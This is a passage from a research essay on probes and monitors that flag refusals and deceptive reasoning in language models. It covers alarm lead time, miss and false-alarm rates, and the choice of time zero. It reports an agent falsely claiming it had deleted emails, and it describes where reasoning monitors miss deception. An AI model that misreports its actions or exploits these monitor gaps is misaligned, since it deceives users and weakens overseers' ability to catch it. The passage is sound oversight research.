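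The sharp drop in this curve is better evidence about individual responses than the gradual rise. The drop happens at a fixed series of tokens that closes the reasoning. These tokens come at the end of every response, so they line up well in the average, and the drop must also be sharp in many individual responses. The gradual rise could come from sudden changes at different places in different responses, which rescaling would spread out further.

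It is less clear what the drop means. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on the final token position, using refusals of harmful requests and ordinary replies to ordinary requests. The two groups differ in topic as well as outcome, so a high score during the reasoning could simply mean that the text is about something harmful. At the closing tokens, a low score could mean that the next words won't be an apology. In that case, the score could fall sharply even if the model had been heading towards compliance for some time. Generating continuations from several points before the closing tokens would show whether the probability of refusal was high until then.

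*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) shows how much the opening words of a refusal can differ from the rest of it. The paper examines unanswerable factual questions, which a model can decline or answer with an invented fact. In two of the three small models, a probe applied before the first token of the reply was better than the wording of the question at distinguishing upcoming refusals from wrong answers, by 7.4 and 16.3 percentage points.

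But when Kazei made one of these models begin with its usual refusal phrase, only about a third of the replies were real refusals. In the rest, the model went on to answer the question. Kazei concludes that the direction found in the activations "gates the opening speech act rather than the knowledge behind it". These models answered without reasoning first, and declining to answer a question is different from refusing a harmful request. The same check would still be useful for safety refusals. A researcher could take replies that begin the same way and test whether a probe predicts how each whole reply turns out.

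### What an early warning is worth

The difference between switches and ramps matters most to someone who wants to stop a response before it does harm. In the earlier example of ten responses, each response jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 in a single sentence, so an alarm set at 0.3 gives no warning before the score reaches 0.9. In the average score, the warning appears to last 28 sentences, because the average passes 0.3 at sentence 12 and reaches 0.9 at sentence 40. If all ten responses were true ramps with almost the same average, the alarm would go off at sentence 10 and give 30 sentences of warning.

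A sudden switch can still provide a warning if the harmful act comes later. Suppose each of the ten responses makes a deceptive statement at sentence 41. An alarm at the switch would come 19 sentences earlier on average, but the warning would range from 1 to 37 sentences. In the deceptive responses from Qwen-7B that had a commitment point, about a third of the reasoning remained after that point on average, or some 14 sentences in a response of typical length. The standard deviation was 22 percentage points, so many responses would have far less reasoning left.

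Anyone who claims that a monitor gives early warning should therefore report how it performs on individual responses.

| Figure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Lead time | the distance from the first alarm to the harmful act in each response, with its spread as well as its average |
| Misses | the share of harmful responses with no alarm before the act |
| False alarms | the share of harmless responses with an alarm at any point |

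False alarms have to be counted over whole responses because each sentence is another chance for one. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 33% of harmless 40-sentence responses.

The agent experiments by Li and colleagues show how the choice of time zero can make a monitor look better than it would be in use. The score of 90.4% comes from counting back seven steps from the decisive step. A monitor running during the task has to count from the start, because the decisive step hasn't happened yet. When the researchers counted from the start, their detectors scored near chance at first and reached 80.0% only after ten steps. The two figures come from partly different sets of runs, but the second was measured under conditions closer to real use.

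Even with the better result, most of the detector's alarms would be false if deception were rare. Seven steps before the decisive one, its miss rate and false-alarm rate averaged about 17%. If both rates were 17% and one run in a hundred were deceptive, the detector would raise 83 correct alarms and about 1,680 false ones in 10,000 runs.

A monitor that reads the reasoning has a different weakness. Yuan and colleagues asked another model to predict the final recommendation from the text before the decision became explicit. It correctly identified about 97% of the responses that ended in honesty but only 53% of those that ended in deception. Together, these figures mean that about 95% of its predictions of deception would have been right in their balanced sample, although Yuan and colleagues describe the 53% as no better than chance. The monitor raised few false alarms but missed almost half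 of the deceptive responses. It made one prediction per response, at a point chosen by someone who already knew where the decision appeared, so the result doesn't show how early it could have raised the alarm.

Benchmarks for agents often leave out lead time as well. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on everyday tasks averaging 16 turns and compared what each agent reported with what it had done. In one case, an agent that had run out of queries deleted no emails but reported that it had deleted them all. The researchers also trained probes to detect such reports and scored each run by its highest-scoring token. This may be a reasonable way to find deceptive runs afterwards, but the highest score could come from the false report itself, which is too late to prevent the deception. The probes also read the transcripts through a different model from the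 ones that wrote them, so they can't show when the original agent's internal state changed.
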